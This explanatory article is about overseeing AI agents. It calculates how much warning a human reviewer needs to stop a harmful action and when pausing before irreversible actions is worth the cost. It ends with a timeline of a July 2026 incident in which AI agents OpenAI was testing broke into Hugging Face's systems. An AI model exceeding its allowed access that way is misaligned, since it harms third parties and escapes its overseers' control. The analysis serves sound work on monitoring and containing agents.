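Suppose the shop's agent takes an action every 6 seconds, and the name of the wrong database appears on the screen three actions before the deletion. A reviewer who is watching has 18 seconds to stop the agent. Half of reviewers need 20 seconds or less to recognise the problem and press stop, and 95 per cent need a minute or less. If these times are lognormal and the stop works at once, the chance of stopping the agent too late depends on how early the first sign appears.

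| First visible sign | Time available | Late interventions |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion itself | None | 100% |
| 3 actions earlier | 18 seconds | 56% |
| 5 actions earlier | 30 seconds | 27% |
| 10 actions earlier | 60 seconds | 5% |
| 20 actions earlier | 120 seconds | 0.4% |

To give 95 per cent of reviewers enough time, the sign would have to appear

60 seconds ÷ 6 seconds per action = 10 actions

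before the harm. An agent twice as fast would need 20 actions' warning. Nobody can count on so early a sign, so the agent should pause before any action that is both irreversible and seriously harmful if wrong. For actions that the user can easily undo, interruption is enough.

If a reviewer took 30 seconds to approve each of the 600 actions the shop's agent takes in an hour, that hour's work would take five hours to review. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible. If the shop's agent paused only for irreversible actions, at that rate it would pause about five times an hour and take up 2.4 minutes of the reviewer's time. If the reviewer was busy elsewhere and took 3 minutes to reach each request, an hour's work would take the agent about 17 minutes longer, mostly because of the waiting.

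The 0.8 per cent is a rough guide, because a Claude model classified the actions and couldn't always tell real ones from simulated ones. An agent that answers customers' emails would have a far higher share of irreversible actions.

A pause is worth its cost if

*p* × *s* × *H* > *c*.

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *s* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, *H* the cost of the harm and *c* the cost of the pause. If one irreversible action in 500 is wrong, reviewers catch 70 per cent of those and each pause costs $5, pausing pays for itself when the harm would cost more than about $3,600. Deleting a day's orders could easily cost that much, but a clumsy message to a colleague rarely would.

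The reviewer may catch fewer than 70 per cent of wrong requests. With five requests an hour and one in 500 wrong, the reviewer would see a wrong one about once every 100 hours of the agent's work. If inattention reduced the share caught to 20 per cent, the harm would have to exceed $12,500 to justify the same pause.

Engineers can avoid some pauses by making actions reversible. If the shop's database keeps deleted records for 30 days, the time to harm rises from seconds to a month. If an email program holds each message for a minute before sending it, a reviewer who is watching gets the same 60 seconds that a warning sign ten actions earlier would give, and the agent doesn't have to wait. These measures work only if somebody checks during that time.

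A pause also depends on software recognising which actions are irreversible. A delete command is obvious, but an agent may run a harmlessly named script that contains one. Uploading a confidential file is also irreversible once people have read it, even though nothing is deleted.

### The Hugging Face incident as a timeline

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a public statement by OpenAI (2026).

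| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents carried it out |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI points to unexpected behaviour by its models |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its agents were the likely source, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 | OpenAI makes the connection public |
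| 23 | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work with the family of experimental models involved |
| 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version from that family, which it had found later |

Two organisations could have intervened, and each had its own detection delay. OpenAI ran the agents and could have stopped them at the source, but it didn't connect them to the attack until nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. OpenAI started containment the same day, which was fairly quick but too late to prevent the break-in. It acknowledges that it could have acted sooner on some earlier signals.

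Hugging Face's own detection delay is harder to establish. On Thursday 16 July, it wrote that it had detected the attack "earlier this week". But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on Monday 13 July, Hugging Face would have detected it on Saturday, in the previous week. The published dates are therefore not enough to establish how long Hugging Face took to notice the attack and how long it took to stop it.

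Stabilisation took longer than the attack. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked and replaced the affected passwords and access keys, and checked that nobody had tampered with the software it publishes. It used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would usually take days. When it disclosed the attack, three days after the break-in ended, it was still checking whether the agents had reached any customers' data.
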